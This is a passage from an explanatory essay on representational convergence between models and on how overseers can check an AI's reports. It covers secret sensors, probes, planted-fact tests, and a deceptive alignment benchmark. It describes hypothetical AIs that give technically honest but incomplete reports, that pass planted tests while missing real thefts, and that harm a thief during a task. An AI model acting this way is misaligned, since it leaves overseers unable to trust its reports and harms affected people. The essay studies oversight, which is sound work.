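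When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between the models stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This may be enough for an overseer to learn whether there is a car, but not which way it is facing.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the earlier trend, in which models with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge agreed more with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that better captions largely restore this trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Agreement between language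 and vision models rose above 0.3 on some image collections, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests again used 1,024 pairs at a time, so they don't show that the models agree on fine details.

### A shared world or shared data

Networks may also converge because they learn from the same data. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models and controlled how much their data and tasks overlapped. Pairs with more overlap of either kind had more similar representations, and the effect was strongest when both kinds increased together.

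One of their experiments trained every model on the same images of coloured shapes and digits but varied the labels. At one extreme, one model of a pair sorted the images by shape and the other by digit. At the other extreme, both sorted them by shape, digit and colour. This design separates the effect of the task from that of the data. The experiment suggests that even when the images are the same, what a system represents depends partly on what its trainers ask it to distinguish.

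Large models share much of their training data because developers take it from the same websites. People wrote the text and took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, with cameras designed for human eyes. Models' agreement on the concept of a car may therefore reflect human habits as well as the structure of the world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) supports the convergence hypothesis but describes separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world as an open problem.

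Some of the similarity may not come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models were more alike (0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) than trained ones (0.612). But *Displacement Geometry* used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks, so the result depends heavily on the choice of measure.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. Suppose a signal inside a network switches on for both the diamond and a good photograph of it. The signal could represent "diamond" or "diamond or photograph of a diamond". Finding exactly the same signal in two networks would not settle which. The paper suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. For example, if the vault's AI sends a guard when a photograph replaces the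 diamond, it must have some way of telling them apart.

On balance, the evidence suggests that systems that learn from human data share broad categories. This helps an overseer whatever the cause, but an AI trained mainly on something else, such as molecular simulations, might not share them.

### If everyone had the same concepts

If the natural abstraction hypothesis were true in its strongest form, Ruth could tell any robot about her laptop and be sure it understood. But Omar also has the concept of a laptop, and he still doesn't mind if the coffee passes over Ruth's. The conditions for a natural latent are about predictions, not anyone's reward function.

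*Convergence of abstractions*, a short research page, asks when differences between people's abstractions come from mistakes and when they come from different goals. If the convergence hypothesis were true, it would help with the mistakes, but the differences in goals would remain.

Suppose the AI running the vault shares all our concepts and stops a thief by locking him in an airless room. The insurer wants to know whether the diamond is still there. The family that lent it also wants to know whether the machinery scratched it, and the thief's sister wants to know whether he is alive. The report "diamond secure" is honest and uses only natural concepts, but it is no use to the sister. If there are 20 facts about the night and a report has room for three, the AI could write 1,140 honest reports. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't determine which one it should send.

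### What an overseer can check

An overseer can ask for the raw data alongside the summary, as NHTSA did when it asked Waymo for video of the school bus incidents. This can expose omissions in the summary, provided the data shows what was left out and somebody has time to look. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator camera images and lidar measurements. The operator receives all the drone's data but can't interpret the lidar points, so the drone may still detect much more about the objects around it than she can.

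If someone has tampered with the camera, the raw image is false too. The overseer could keep one sensor secret from the AI, such as a scale under the diamond, so the AI can't account for it when planning. *Some hacky ELK ideas*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests this would work best when the secret sensor collects a different kind of data that takes separate work to fake. A photograph in front of the camera wouldn't fool the scale, though a glass copy of the right weight would fool both. The post also notes that the AI knows which signs of tampering to look for, while people don't.

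The overseer could also ask for several reports, each on a different concern. One might cover the diamond, another any damage to the building, and a third any injuries. This makes omissions less likely, but each extra report can be wrong, as many of VisionPal's answers to follow-up questions were.

Using a second AI for some of the reports helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of injuries independently, both will miss 1% of injuries, but if they share a blind spot, both could miss as many as 10%. Comparing their internal representations is a poor way to check whether they make different mistakes. In Usama and Chang's experiments, models had more similar representations when they gave different answers than when they gave the same one.

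An overseer can bypass the AI's report with a probe, a simple program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Because a probe uses those numbers, the impossibility result for training based only on behaviour does not apply to it. But someone still has to label the examples it learns from. If those labels record what people believed, the probe may learn to detect human beliefs instead of the truth, as a reporter can.

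Results so far are mixed. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one language model's internal numbers whether it would answer a question correctly, then tested them on other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, so the models seemed to make little use of it. Moving probes between models is a demanding test, and they may do better on the model they were trained on.

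Newer methods look more promising. Wizwand's leaderboard *Latent Knowledge Elicitation on Deceptive Alignment Benchmark (DAB)* (2026) lists results for two small language models on 400 scenarios. Direct probing recovered the right answer about 61% of the time. The best method, MechELK, did so about 80% of the time, so an overseer who relied on it would still be wrong in about one case in five. The task may also get harder, since the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

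Overseers can also test an AI with planted facts. The vault's owner could secretly replace the diamond with a glass copy, make sure some of the AI's sensors register the difference, and ask whether the diamond is there. A reporter that only predicts what people would conclude from the camera image will answer yes. An honest reporter might also answer yes if the AI hasn't noticed the swap, so the owner needs to repeat the test with copies that are easier to detect.

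An AI can also leave an important fact out of its report when it has no reason to hide it. In the 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues, some models were worse than lay people at picking out what mattered in a cluttered story.

If developers also train the AI on the planted cases, the tests become less informative, because a simulator could learn to predict what the person who set the test knows. It would then pass every planted test and still fail to report a real theft that fooled everyone. The owner should therefore keep some kinds of test out of the training data.

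She also needs a lot of tests. An AI that leaves out 5% of important facts has about a 5% chance of passing 60 independent tests in a row. Even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of fact she thought to plant. If all 60 tests involve a missing diamond, the thief's sister can't conclude from them that the AI would report an injured man.
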